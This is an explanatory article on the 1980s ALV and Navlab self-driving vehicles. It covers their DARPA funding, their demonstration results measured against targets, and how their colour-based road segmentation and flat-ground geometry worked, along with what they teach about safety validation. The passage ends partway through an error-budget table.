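# The 1980s ALV and Navlab self-driving vehicles and what they teach about safety validation

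## The ALV and Navlab projects of the 1980s

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) and the Navlab were two experimental vehicles of the mid-1980s that followed roads by computer vision, with computers steering them using images from an on-board video camera. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the ALV, an eight-wheeled machine about ten feet tall, and ran it on a test track outside Denver. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built the Navlab, short for Navigation Laboratory, out of a commercial van. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, funded both.

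Each team had to show its sponsor that its vehicle could drive. This was a modest precursor to what engineers now call safety validation, which means gathering and judging evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Such evidence holds only for conditions like those in which the team collected it. Engineers now call the conditions a system is designed to handle, such as roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. The road-following vehicles of the 1980s had a narrow domain. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists daylight, dry conditions and well-defined road edges among the domain's limits.

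### Strategic Computing

Both vehicles belonged to Strategic Computing, a programme that DARPA launched in October 1983 to create what it called machine intelligence. The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), started from the complaint that military computers could not cope with surprises. Its example was an automatic aircraft-tracking radar used in a recent conflict. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of each group until it lost all four aircraft. Programmers at home then needed several days to write a fix and get it to the field.

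DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The budget for 1984 to 1986 was $295 million, of which only $48 million, about a sixth, was for military applications. More than half was for the "technology base", meaning research on vision, speech, expert systems, computer design and chips.

The applications were far more important than their share of the money suggests, because DARPA used them to sell the programme to Congress. A Good Science Project essay that relies on interviews by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describes a dispute inside the agency. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund broad research and let uses emerge. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would never pay for something called a technology base. He thought politicians would want to know what a commander in the field would get, and when. Cooper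 won, and the plan promised an assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle-planning system for the Navy, and a vehicle for the Army that could scout a battlefield by itself.

DARPA also had technical reasons for the applications. It expected a hard practical task to "pull" research forward by creating demand for it. Its plan included tests at realistic scale because a system that works in the laboratory may behave differently in the field. This last reason is close to a modern argument for road testing.

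DARPA and vision researchers negotiated the targets for the vehicle. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped define the applications, asked experienced researchers what they thought they could achieve and when. He found their answers too conservative and, as the Good Science Project quotes him, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, still considered the result "a real stretch". The Army saw no pressing need for a robotic vehicle and did not commit money to its early development.

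### Two projects with one sponsor

In August 1984, Martin Marietta won the ALV contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months with an option for $6 million more. As the integrator, the company had to combine other groups' inventions into a working machine. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) describes how the work was divided. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision methods, Hughes worked on planning software, and the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan (ERIM) developed the laser scanner. The Army's Engineer Topographic Laboratories, which also administered the contract for DARPA, were to map the test area.

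Carnegie Mellon was one of a dozen organisations doing longer-range vision research for the programme, and its task was to build a general vision system that could incorporate the others' results. Its researchers published a paper in 1986 called "Autonomous Land Vehicle Project at CMU", but the vehicle known as the ALV, and nicknamed Alvin, was Martin Marietta's.

The two groups worked together. Thorpe and Kanade's *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (1987) lists three programs that the university gave to Martin Marietta in 1986: a route planner for the Denver site, a program for detecting obstacles with the laser scanner, and another for analysing terrain. People also moved between the groups. Keith Gremban, a co-author of Martin Marietta's papers on the ALV, was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon by the end of that year.

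DARPA paid for a second vehicle because Ohlander suspected that a contractor with milestones to meet would have little reason to try the newest and least reliable research, and wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. The first two Navlab vehicles had a budget of $1.2 million. The work of two DARPA offices now overlapped, since Kelly's office was funding its own vision research for the ALV while the office in charge of vision research was funding a vehicle. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reports that Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, considered the overlap wasteful.

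### The vehicles, their sensors and their computers

The ALV and the Navlab divided driving into much the same stages, and these are still standard. Sensors collect data, and perception turns the data into a description of the road and the objects on it. A planning stage, which the ALV's engineers called reasoning, uses that description to choose a path. A control stage then operates the steering and drive to follow the path.

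The ALV was a steel and fibreglass box on an all-terrain chassis. Diesel engines powered it, and it turned by slowing or reversing the wheels on one side. According to Leighty and Lane, the chassis could manage 72 km/h on a good surface and 29 km/h on rough ground, so the machinery was not the reason the vehicle drove slowly. A colour video camera on a motorised mount looked down the road. The laser scanner swept a beam across the scene and calculated distances from the phase shift between outgoing and returning light, producing a 64 by 256 grid of distances with a range of about 20 metres. A navigation unit tracked position and heading.

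Inside the vehicle, a Vicom image processor analysed the images and a set of Intel processors did the planning and steering. The Vicom was close to its limit at 10 km/h. It could not analyse video and laser data at the same time, so the software had to select one. The test operator held a deadman switch to halt the vehicle if it left its course.

Carnegie Mellon's first outdoor vehicle under the programme was the Terregator, a six-wheeled robot about the size of a desk. It sent camera images by radio to computers elsewhere, and the researchers regularly had trouble with the link. In 1986 it drove the campus pavements at 10 cm/s, using the laser scanner to tell concrete steps from the concrete ramp beside them.

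The Navlab solved the radio problem by carrying its computers and researchers on board. *NAVLAB* (Dowling, Guzikowski and colleagues, 1987) describes a 1985 General Motors van chassis (Thorpe and Kanade call it a Chevrolet) with a custom steel body tall enough to stand in. The vehicle weighed about 5.4 tonnes and had five racks of equipment, a 20-kilowatt generator and an air conditioner to keep the electronics from overheating. Sun workstations ran the vision and planning programs, while four Intel processor boards controlled the motion. Its main sensors were a colour camera and an ERIM laser scanner, as on the ALV.

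The Navlab also kept its driver's seat. Its engineers assumed that the higher-level software would sometimes fail, so they let a person take over at any moment. A light touch on the brake pedal returned the van to manual control, and the steering motor was weak enough for a driver to overpower. A person who sits ready to take over is now called a safety operator.

### What the ALV was supposed to do, and what it did

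*The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) contains Martin Marietta's schedule of demonstrations. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987), written by the engineers who built the vision system, reports the 1986 results. The 1987 results come from the National Research Council.

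| Date | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h on a smooth road, steering by vision for more than 75% of the distance | About 1 km at 3 to 5 km/h, depending on the account, with about 85% by vision |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h with sharp corners, entirely by vision | Passed, though the distance is uncertain |
| 1986 | 20 km at 20 km/h, with intersections and obstacles | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: steered around obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
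| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h, avoiding natural obstacles | From August: runs of several kilometres at 3.5 to 5 km/h, about 75% of them completed |

The first demonstration took place on 31 May 1985 in front of 80 military and academic officials, according to Lockheed Martin, the successor to Martin Marietta. Sources disagree on the vehicle's speed. Leighty and Lane give 5 km/h, Lockheed Martin 3 miles per hour (4.8 km/h) and the National Research Council an average of 3 km/h. The Good Science Project reports about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, which works out at 3.6 km/h. If either of the two lower figures is right, the demonstration was called a success even though the vehicle covered the distance but missed its target speed.

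The details of the November 1985 test are less certain. Leighty and Lane report that the vehicle drove 5 km at 10 km/h at the end of that year, but their paper is dated October 1985, so the figure was either a forecast or added later. Turk and colleagues do not mention the test and give 4.5 km as the longest distance in any public demonstration up to early 1987.

The plan for 1986 was to combine distance, speed and obstacle avoidance, but the ALV achieved them separately. Its top speed on the 4.5 km run, which included an almost hairpin turn, was 10 km/h, and it reached 20 km/h on a stretch of road without obstacles. Later summaries differ from the engineers' own account, which is probably the one to trust because it is the earliest and claims the least. The Good Science Project describes the vehicle driving at 20 km/h on a 10 km track with intersections and some obstacles, and the National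 Research Council dates the 20 km/h to 1987.

The size of the ALV's shortfall also depends on which schedule is used. Leighty and Lane, writing for the Army in the same year as Lowrie and colleagues, gave the 1986 target as 5 km at up to 20 km/h. The ALV's 4.5 km was close to that distance but less than a quarter of the 20 km in Martin Marietta's version. Leighty and Lane's schedule also included a 1990 target of 50 km on paved and unpaved roads at up to 50 km/h. DARPA had originally planned for 80 km/h on roads by then.

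The ALV achieved its best results in the cross-country runs of 1987. In August, using planning software from Hughes, it made what the National Research Council calls the first autonomous cross-country traverse based on sensor data. In *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV*, Daily, Harris and colleagues (1988) report two key experiments in which the vehicle avoided both known and unknown obstacles. Over about a year of trials, it drove around scrub oaks, gullies and rock outcrops on ground with slopes of more than 15 degrees. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, only two or three times as fast as the ALV.

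The scanner could reliably detect obstacles only if they were at least two to three feet high. The 75% completion rate comes from routes the team chose that contained nothing smaller, and even there one run in four failed. The National Research Council warns that the speeds reached in these selected scenarios do not predict performance on unknown terrain. The same caution is now written into a system's operational design domain, which specifies the conditions it is designed to operate in.

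In 1986, Carnegie Mellon's Navlab drove a narrow, winding asphalt path through Schenley Park, next to the campus, at 10 cm/s, or almost three hours per kilometre. Thorpe and Kanade called this "a slow shuffle" and said they had deliberately put competence before speed. The path had shadows, puddles, fallen leaves and joggers, and the van stopped for obstacles it could not get around. They reported many tens of runs in which the van never left the road or hit anything. The ALV was nearly thirty times faster in June 1986, but the two speeds measure progress on different problems.

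### The end of the ALV programme

After another demonstration in November 1987, DARPA officials and researchers met to discuss the project's second phase. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He thought the company spent much of its time looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for outside researchers. Few came, and many of those who did mainly wanted to take home images from its sensors.

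That left the ALV with high costs and few users. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would need another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army still had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that the ALV was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter. The National Research Council gives 1989 as the end date, which may reflect when the work wound down.

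Historians and participants disagree about what the funding achieved. Roland concludes that the ALV was meant to drive new technology but stifled it, because fear of a public failure kept the engineers from trying untested ideas. The Good Science Project thinks the ALV may have done more for the underlying research than the pilot's assistant and the naval planning system combined. But much of its evidence comes from the Navlab, which had no yearly speed targets to meet, and that fits Roland's argument. Kelly, who ran the ALV programme, told FlightGlobal (2010) that almost everything in the field had originated with the ALV. That is a large claim, but according to the National Research Council, the ALV was the first mobile robot to combine a colour camera with a laser scanner.

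### Munich, and the road to driverless taxis

Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University in Munich achieved the fastest vision-guided driving of the decade, reaching 100 km/h on the autobahn, five times the ALV's top speed. Their system looked for road edges and a few other features in small patches of the image, and by 1989 each patch had its own special-purpose computer, twelve in all. Motorways are regular enough for this to work, so the system's speed, like the ALV's, depended on the road as well as the vehicle. Relying on so little of the image also made the system fragile. The National Research Council notes that shadows, puddles, dirt and flaws in the road surface could confuse it, and that it did not detect obstacles at all.

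Work on the Navlab continued after the ALV project ended. From 1989 a neural network called ALVINN (not to be confused with Alvin, the ALV) steered it by imitating a human driver, and in 1995 a later vehicle in the series steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States. In the 2000s DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with its Grand Challenges, races in which Carnegie Mellon competed. Google hired engineers from the competing teams for the project that became Waymo, whose taxis now carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

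## Finding the road by colour

Before either vehicle could steer, its computers had to work out which parts of the camera image showed road. This step, called segmentation, divides an image into regions, here road and non-road. Both teams relied mainly on colour. A digital colour image stores each pixel's red, green and blue brightness as three numbers, and the teams' programs sorted pixels by those numbers.

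Carnegie Mellon's researchers had first tried looking for edges. *Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1990) describes an early program that searched for strong, parallel edges pointing in roughly the expected direction. It worked well on clean campus pavements. On a bicycle path, however, tree trunks sometimes cast shadows along the path, and the program followed the shadows because their edges were straight, parallel and stronger than the path's own.

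### Red minus Blue

Martin Marietta's engineers built the ALV's method on something they noticed at the Denver test site. In the red part of the image, the pavement looked darker than the dirt beside it. In the blue part, it looked brighter. Subtracting blue from red therefore made the boundary between the two stand out. Turk and colleagues called the method "Red minus Blue", and its typical formula was:

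value = 0.5 × red + 0 × green − 0.5 × blue

Dirt got a high value and pavement a low one. The program turned the colour picture into a binary image by labelling every pixel below a threshold as road and the rest as non-road.

Turk and Marra's *Color road segmentation and video obstacle detection* (1986) treats each pixel as a point in a three-dimensional space whose axes are red, green and blue. Road pixels form one cluster in this space and dirt pixels another, and a plane can separate them. The three weights in the formula set the tilt of the plane, and the threshold sets its position. The engineers found that green helped very little in the roads and conditions they had met, so they gave it a weight of zero. That reduced the problem to drawing a line between two clusters on a graph of red against blue, which took less computing.

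The engineers could often choose the weights by hand at the start of a run and keep them. But the best tilt changed with the weather, the season and the colour response of the camera, so they also developed a way to calculate the tilt from the current image. The program sampled road pixels, found the direction in which their cluster was longest, and set the dividing line parallel to it. The cluster is long mainly because some parts of a road are brighter than others. If red and blue rise by equal amounts as the road gets brighter, the calculation gives equal and opposite weights, as in the formula above.

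### Where to sample

The threshold was harder to set than the weights. The first version of the program adjusted the contrast of every image to a standard distribution and then applied a fixed threshold. This was unreliable because the road's share of the picture varied, and the adjustment was too slow for the hardware. The engineers switched to calculating the threshold from a sample of pixels they expected to be road.

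At first the program sampled 125 fixed positions in the image. On bends, some of these positions fell on dirt or grass instead of road. The engineers solved this with "power windowing", in which the program used the vehicle's measured movement to calculate where the road outline from the previous image should appear in the new one, and sampled only inside it. At top speed the ALV could travel up to 18 metres between images, so the old outline covered only the bottom of the new image. The program therefore extended the sampling window to a fixed distance ahead of the vehicle. The larger window also made it less likely that all the samples would come from one patch of dirt, shadow or stained road.

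Power windowing made each result depend on the one before. If the program misplaced the road in one image, it would sample the wrong ground in the next and set its threshold from that sample. Carnegie Mellon's early colour programs had a similar dependence. Wallace (1987), in *Robot road following by adaptive color classification and shape tracking*, reports that his program could steer reliably as long as it had either a reasonable colour model from the previous image or a reasonable estimate of the road's position. He does not claim that it could steer reliably with neither.

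### Why the first sampled threshold failed

The engineers first calculated the sampled threshold as the mean of the samples plus a fixed number of standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their mean. Shadows, potholes, dirt and patches of new tarmac all made this formula unreliable.

| Surface (invented values) | Red | Green | Blue | Red minus Blue value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
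| Sunlit pavement | 120 | 125 | 130 | −5 |
| Shaded pavement | 40 | 65 | 90 | −25 |
| Dirt shoulder | 150 | 140 | 130 | +10 |
| Shaded ditch beside the road | 30 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

Suppose the program samples ten pixels of sunlit pavement and gets −7, −6, −6, −5, −5, −5, −5, −4, −4 and −3. The mean is −5 and the standard deviation is about 1.1. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about −1.7, so all ten pixels count as road and the dirt shoulder, at +10, does not.

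If a shadow covers four of the ten positions, the samples become −6, −5, −5, −5, −5, −4 and four values of −25. The mean drops to −13, but the standard deviation rises to 9.8, which raises the cut-off to about +16. The program then labels the dirt shoulder as road, even though the road and the shoulder have not changed.

The engineers replaced the mean with the median of the highest sampled values, typically the top 15. Turk and Marra describe the program setting the threshold a small constant distance above the highest road values. In the invented example, a scaled-down version might take the median of the top three samples and add 3. Without the shadow, the top three are −3, −4 and −4, so the cut-off is −1. With the shadow, they are −4, −5 and −5, so the cut-off is −2. The shadow moves the cut-off by only 1 because its pixels have low values and never reach the top three. Most potholes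 and tarmac patches also had lower values than ordinary pavement, so the same method worked for them.

The new threshold did not always work for dirt, whose values are higher than the pavement's. In the example, one dirt sample does no harm, since the median of +10, −3 and −4 is still −3. Two dirt samples raise the median to +10 and the cut-off to +13, so the program classifies the shoulder as road again. With the real program's top 15, eight dirt samples would be needed, or about 6% of the original 125. A large patch of dirt would therefore affect the threshold but a little scattered dirt would not, which may explain why the engineers' two papers differ in tone. Turk and Marra say the new threshold is more reliable when there is dirt on the road, while Turk and colleagues, a year later, call dirt a "nagging exception".

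### Tracing the road's edges

The program next traced the road's edges in the two-valued image. It first drew an artificial border around the image, including a false horizon, to avoid tracing the road's edge into the sky. It then searched upwards from the bottom quarter of the image until it met a boundary between road and non-road, which it followed in both directions. It skipped some rows and columns to save time.

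The program ignored isolated blobs inside the road. If the trace reached the artificial border at the left or right of the picture, it recorded that the road's edge was out of view on that side. It then chose up to ten points on each edge, averaging neighbouring points to smooth out noise, and converted them into positions on the ground. These points formed the scene model, the description of the road that the vision system passed to the navigation system.

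Tracing was quick but sensitive to mistakes at the road's edge. If the program labelled a strip of ground next to the pavement as road, the trace ran around the outside of that strip and the scene model showed the road as wider than it was.

### What the ALV could not handle

Shaded ground beside the road caused this kind of mistake. In the table above, the shaded ditch has a value of −10, well below any sensible cut-off, so the program would label it as road. Changing the cut-off does not help, because one low enough to exclude the ditch would also exclude the sunlit pavement.

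The engineers tried two remedies, one of which they called "shadow boxing". The program drew rectangles on the graph of red against blue, around the colours of sunlit road and of shaded road, and accepted only pixels inside them as road, instead of everything on one side of a line. The engineers had considered a second dividing line, but its position was very sensitive to noise because the camera recorded so little information in dark areas. By early 1987 they had tested shadow boxing but had not used it to drive the vehicle.

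The other remedy was colour normalisation, which uses blue's share of a pixel's total brightness. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 110 and 120 is 36% blue, and so is one half as bright, at 50, 55 and 60. A shadow that only dimmed the road would therefore leave blue's share unchanged. The method's weakness is that it assumes light in the shade has a similar mix of colours to direct sunlight. Turk and colleagues found that normalisation worked well in very sunny conditions, when shadows were a problem for Red minus Blue, but they judged Red minus Blue the most dependable of their methods overall and had used versions of it in every formal demonstration up to then.

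They list four conditions that had proved difficult:

- dirt on the road
- reflections from the road surface when the sun was low
- shadows on the road
- tarmac patches from repairs

Low sun is a different problem from the other three. A surface that reflects the sun like a mirror appears to the camera as the colour of the sunlight, whatever the colour of the pavement, so the sampled colours contain little information about the road.

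According to Lowrie and colleagues, the rules of the first public demonstration, in May 1985, allowed the vehicle to follow a stored map of the track wherever its vision system could not find the road. This presumably explains why the ALV drove roughly 15% of the distance without vision. The plan for November removed this allowance and required the vehicle to slow down when its vision system was less confident.

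### The Navlab's colour classes

No single colour threshold could pick out the path that Carnegie Mellon's team chose in Schenley Park. Thorpe and Kanade's report for 1986 describes images containing wet, dry, sunny and shaded areas all at once. The Navlab had also dripped hydraulic fluid on the path. The team therefore used adaptive colour classification, in which the program kept several colour classes for road and several for non-road, and revised them all after every image.

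Each class was a statistical summary of a group of pixels. It recorded their average red, green and blue values, how much each colour varied, how the three varied together, and how common the class was likely to be. For each pixel in a new image, the program calculated which class was most likely to have produced it.

The variation matters as much as the average. Sunlit asphalt is fairly uniform, while grass comes in many shades. In an invented example, asphalt averages 100 on a brightness scale with a standard deviation of 5, and grass averages 140 with a standard deviation of 20. A pixel at 115 is closer to the asphalt average, but it is three standard deviations from asphalt and only one and a quarter from grass. If both classes are equally common, the pixel is about ten times as likely to be grass as asphalt.

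The program then located the road by voting, whereas the ALV's traced the edge of the road pixels. This program considered many possible roads, each defined by its sideways position and angle. Every pixel labelled as road added votes to all the possible roads that would contain it, and pixels labelled as non-road subtracted votes, scaled by a factor of 0.2. The program also weighted each vote by its confidence in the pixel's label. It took the position and angle with the most votes as the road.

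After the vote, the program used the winning road to update its colours:

1. It divided the image into four regions: the upper part of the road, the lower part of the road, and the ground to the left and right. It left out a strip 64 pixels wide along the road's edges, in case the position was slightly wrong or the road curved.
2. It calculated the average colour of each region, which gave it two road classes and two non-road classes.
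3. It reassigned each pixel to the class with the nearest average. Pixels in the road regions could only join a road class, and pixels outside could only join a non-road class.
4. It recalculated the averages and repeated the process, typically three times, or until no pixel changed class.
5. It used the final groups to calculate the full statistics for classifying the next image.

The third step was risky because if the vote placed the road on grass, for example, the program learned the grass's colour as a road colour. The excluded strip guarded against small errors in position but not large ones. The team also limited the search by using the previous image and the vehicle's movement to predict roughly where the road should appear.

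### Why the designers assumed a straight, flat road

The Navlab's path was winding, but its program treated the road as straight, flat and of fixed width. Thorpe and Kanade knew that these assumptions were false over any long stretch, but argued that they were nearly true within any single image.

Their main reason was that errors can distort a more flexible model in more ways. If a few grass pixels look like road, a program that can adjust only the road's position and angle will place it slightly wrong. A program that can also adjust curves and slopes might fit those pixels with a sharp bend that does not exist. Some shapes are also ambiguous in a single image. A road that seems too wide in the distance might be getting wider or going uphill.

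The planning program also treated the road as straight, which Thorpe and Kanade give as one reason the Navlab drove slowly. At 10 cm/s the error did not matter much, because the van could take a new image before it reached the point where the real path was far from the straight line.

### A failure rate "close to 0"

Thorpe and Kanade wrote that when the program ran on the Navlab and had predictions of where the road should appear, its failure rate was "close to 0". They gave no figure and did not say whether they counted failures per image, per run or per kilometre. The supporting evidence is many tens of trouble-free runs in Schenley Park, during which the system processed thousands of camera and laser images.

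Those runs all took place within about three months of one autumn and winter. According to the project's chronology, the Navlab first drove with vision running on its own computers in October 1986, and the report covers work up to 14 January 1987. The team had tested the program on recordings from a wider range of conditions, but those tests could not show whether the van would have stayed on the road.

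Tens of successful runs are also consistent with a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a car. If the true rate were one failure in 20 runs, a team would still have about a one in 13 chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. The claim is believable as a description of how the van behaved on its home path, but it doesn't show how the van would behave on another road.

The team listed three causes of the remaining failures. Leaves or snow could cover the road, so that one of the road classes and one of the non-road classes looked the same. The light could change so much between two images, for example when the sun came out from behind a cloud, that none of the colours learned from the first fitted the second. Very bright sun and very dark shadow together could exceed the camera's range, so that colour washed out in the bright areas and was lost in noise in the dark ones.

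This list does not include ordinary shadows and repair patches, which had troubled the ALV. Multiple colour classes could represent a shaded road and a sunlit road at once. But leaves and snow troubled the Navlab much as dirt had troubled the ALV, because in each case the same material lay both on the road and beside it.

### SCARF and YARF

Carnegie Mellon developed the colour method further in a program called SCARF (Supervised Classification Applied to Road Following). *Color Vision For Road Following* (Crisman and Thorpe, 1989) describes a version that combined two colour cameras, giving six numbers per pixel instead of three. Crisman and Thorpe designed it for sunshine and shadow under constant light. For days when clouds kept covering and uncovering the sun, they wrote a slower program, UNSCARF, which grouped the pixels of each image into regions by similarity and then looked for the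 set of regions that together best matched the shape of a road. Because UNSCARF did not need colours learned under the previous light, a sudden change in light affected it less.

By 1990 SCARF typically used four road classes and four non-road classes. It also handled leaves better. When dry leaves lay both on and off the road, the program calculated nearly equal probabilities for the two, so those pixels had little influence on the vote. Thorpe and Kanade reported in 1990 that even passing clouds no longer disrupted it. The program shrank its images to as small as 30 by 32 pixels and processed one about every two seconds, so the light changed only slightly from one image to the next. The claim about clouds is stronger than the one Crisman and Thorpe made in 1989, and it depends on the light changing slowly compared with the two-second cycle.

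In other tests, SCARF drove the Navlab on bicycle paths, gravel, dirt roads and suburban streets without lane markings. The hardest was a dirt road through a forest, where the road differed from the ground around it mainly in having fewer leaves. SCARF could also find junctions. After locating the main road, it looked for a branch leaving it, and then for further branches from the same point, which was much less work than searching for every road at once. Crisman and Thorpe (1993), in *SCARF*, call the system the first to detect intersections in images without advance knowledge of their shape and location.

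The Navlab carried an experimental parallel computer called Warp, which ran SCARF faster than an ordinary workstation but used approximations for some mathematical functions. The Warp version's classifications were often noisier than the workstation version's, so test results from one version did not fully apply to the other.

YARF (Yet Another Road Follower) was designed for roads with painted lines. Its developers thought that any single way of segmenting an image would sometimes fail, so they gave the program a separate detector for each kind of feature. It found yellow centre lines by hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel. Pure yellow is at 60 degrees, and the developers found that yellow paint stayed within about 30 degrees of that in both sun and shade. It found white lines by looking for a bright bar of the right width and direction. Each detector searched only a small part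 of the image, where a model of the road predicted the line would be.

These detectors also had weaknesses. Grey pixels have no stable hue, so the program had to reject pixels with too little colour. Some grass had almost the same hue as yellow paint, so the program could mistake one for the other. The developers could catch that error because grass produced a far larger yellow area than a painted line would.

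YARF also stopped assuming that the road was straight and instead fitted a curve to the lines it had found over several images. This was reasonable because marked roads bend gradually and keep a constant width. The new methods raised its top speed from 1 km/h to 15 km/h, although the same report elsewhere gives the new speed as 15 miles per hour (24 km/h). The Navlab's mechanical limit was 28 km/h.

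In their 1990 review of earlier systems, the Carnegie Mellon researchers criticised the ALV's program for giving up generality for speed. They thought that allowing only two classes of road colour, sunny and shaded, limited how well it could cope with change. The criticism fits the failures that Martin Marietta's engineers reported. But those engineers had to meet a 20 km/h target with a computer that could barely keep up at half that speed, while the Navlab's first colour program never had to drive faster than a slow walk.

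### What better software could not fix

After six years of work on the Navlab, its team still considered perception the main bottleneck and partly blamed the cameras. The 1990 report describes a narrow field of view, a brightness range too small for scenes with both sun and shadow, and automatic exposure controls that behaved unpredictably. Unpredictable exposure is a particular problem for a method based on colour, because it can change the recorded colour of a road when the road itself has not changed.

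Some of the old failures came from the methods of the time, such as the ALV's single threshold. Others would affect any program today using the same image. No classifier can recover the colour of a completely washed-out pixel, or find a colour difference between the road and the verge when snow covers both equally. A camera with a wider brightness range can reduce glare and deep shadow problems, but it doesn't help when snow hides the road.

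The alternative is to use information from outside the image. The Navlab team was doing this by 1990, on a 0.4-mile (about 650-metre) route through suburban streets in Pittsburgh. At sharp turns the road left the camera's view, and a stored map triggered a switch from vision to dead reckoning, estimating position from the vehicle's own measured movement. The Navlab steered this way until it was lined up with the next street and the road was back in view.

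## Turning the image into a path, and the limit on speed

The ALV's program produced two lists of pixels, one for each edge of the road, but the vehicle needed positions in metres to steer. A pixel gives only a direction, because the point it shows could lie anywhere along a straight line from the lens. Hebert (1988), in slides from Carnegie Mellon, called this the main problem with video cameras, because the image has two dimensions and the vehicle moves in three. To get distances from a single image, the engineers had to assume something about the shape of the ground.

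### The flat-earth assumption

For the first demonstration, in May 1985, Martin Marietta used a method from the University of Maryland. The program assumed that the ground was flat for the first 15 to 20 feet (about 5 to 6 metres). Beyond that, it assumed only that the road's left and right edges were parallel. Parallel lines on the ground appear to meet at a vanishing point in the image, and the position of that point gives the slope of the ground they lie on. The program used these slopes to model the road as a series of flat tiles joined end to end.

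Ragged edges could upset the calculation. In an example from Lowrie and colleagues, a pothole at the side of the road put the vanishing point in the wrong part of the image, and the calculated road folded back over the top of the vehicle.

Experiments soon led the team to a simpler method, the flat-earth model, which treats all the visible road as part of the plane the vehicle is standing on. The program follows the line from the camera through each pixel and finds where it meets that plane. For a point straight ahead:

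distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizontal)

According to Turk and colleagues, the flat-ground method was much faster. It also worked on one pixel at a time, so a mistake at one point on the edge did not spread to the others. But the team had earlier written that the flat-ground assumption generally fails beyond 20 feet, and the nearest points in the scene model were usually about 7 metres (23 feet) ahead. The engineers were therefore using the assumption almost entirely where they had expected it to fail. They defended it only as adequate for the roads and speeds the ALV had met by the end of 1986.

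One weakness was sensitivity to the camera's angle. The ALV's body rocked on its undercarriage, and on an uphill stretch the camera pointed higher than the program assumed. Suppose, using invented values, that the camera is 3 metres above a road 6 metres wide and points 2 degrees too high. The program calculates a distance of 8.9 metres to a point 10 metres away, and 16.1 metres to a point 20 metres away. It calculates a road width of 5.4 metres at the nearer point and 4.9 metres at the further one, so the parallel edges seem to converge. On a downhill stretch, they seemed to spread apart.

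Hills and valleys ahead caused similar errors even when the vehicle was level. If the road rose, the line of sight through a pixel met the imaginary flat plane beyond the real road surface, which made the road look too wide. If the road dropped, it looked too narrow. The team was adding sensors to measure the angle between the body and the undercarriage, but these could correct only for the vehicle's rocking.

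### The hill-and-dale model

To deal with hills, the engineers wrote a second model that assumed a constant road width. It used flat-earth geometry to calculate the width from the nearest pair of edge points. For each pair farther away, it raised or lowered the assumed ground plane until the road had the same width there. In tests, this model was more accurate than the flat-earth model on straight or slightly curved roads that went up and down, when the segmentation was good.

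With poor segmentation, the program could mistake an error in width for a hill. In the example above, with the camera now at the correct angle, suppose the program labels a strip of shaded ground as road, so that the road looks 10% too wide at 20 metres. To restore the correct width, the hill-and-dale model moves those points closer to the camera, placing them about 18 metres away and 27 centimetres above their true height. The flat-earth model would have made the road too wide but left the correctly traced edge where it was.

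The model also had difficulty with bends. It could not represent a banked curve, so it placed the lower edge too high and the outer edge too low. It had to match each point on the left edge with the point directly across the road, which is hard when the outside of the bend is longer than the inside. It also assumed that the road had a constant width, which is false at junctions. In early 1987 the team was still working on these problems, but the flat-earth model had been good enough for the demonstrations.

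### Driving on an old picture

In May 1985 the vision system produced a scene model every 2.4 seconds. Finding the road's edges took about 2 seconds of that, and computing the geometry took the rest. The steering needed correcting more often, so the ALV's control loop adjusted it every 40 milliseconds, or 60 times for each image.

The engineers bridged this gap with a reference trajectory, a path for the vehicle to follow while the computer was still processing the next image. If processing takes a time T, the sequence is:

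1. At time 0, the camera takes image A. The vehicle is following the path from the image before it.
2. At time T, the path from image A is ready. The vehicle starts to follow it, and the camera takes image B.
3. At time 2T, the path from image B is ready, and the vehicle switches to that.

The vehicle was therefore always steering by a picture that was between T and 2T old. At 5 km/h, with T at 2.4 seconds, it had travelled 3.3 to 6.7 metres since the camera took the picture.

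Since the scene model started about 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, a new path also had a gap at the start, and the program filled it with part of the previous path. It fitted three curves to the combined points, joined them without jumps in position or direction, and divided the result into 25-centimetre steps. The steering program then compared the vehicle's position and heading, measured by the navigation unit, with those on the path. Between images, nothing checked the path against the road. If the vehicle reached the end of its path before a new one was ready, it stopped gently.

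### The 1985 error budget

Errors build up along a path like this, so Lowrie and colleagues calculated how long it could safely be. The test track was 6 metres wide on average and the vehicle 3 metres wide, which left 1.5 metres on each side. To keep a margin of safety, the team required the vehicle to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line. They then estimated four errors, where D is the length of the path in metres:

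| Source of error | Estimate | Error at D = 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Control: play in the gears, noise in the steering drive, rounding | 0.3 m | 0.30 m |
| Navigation unit: gyroscope drift, odometer errors | 0.002D | 0.02 m |
| Vision: misplaced road edges | 0.008D | 0.08 m |
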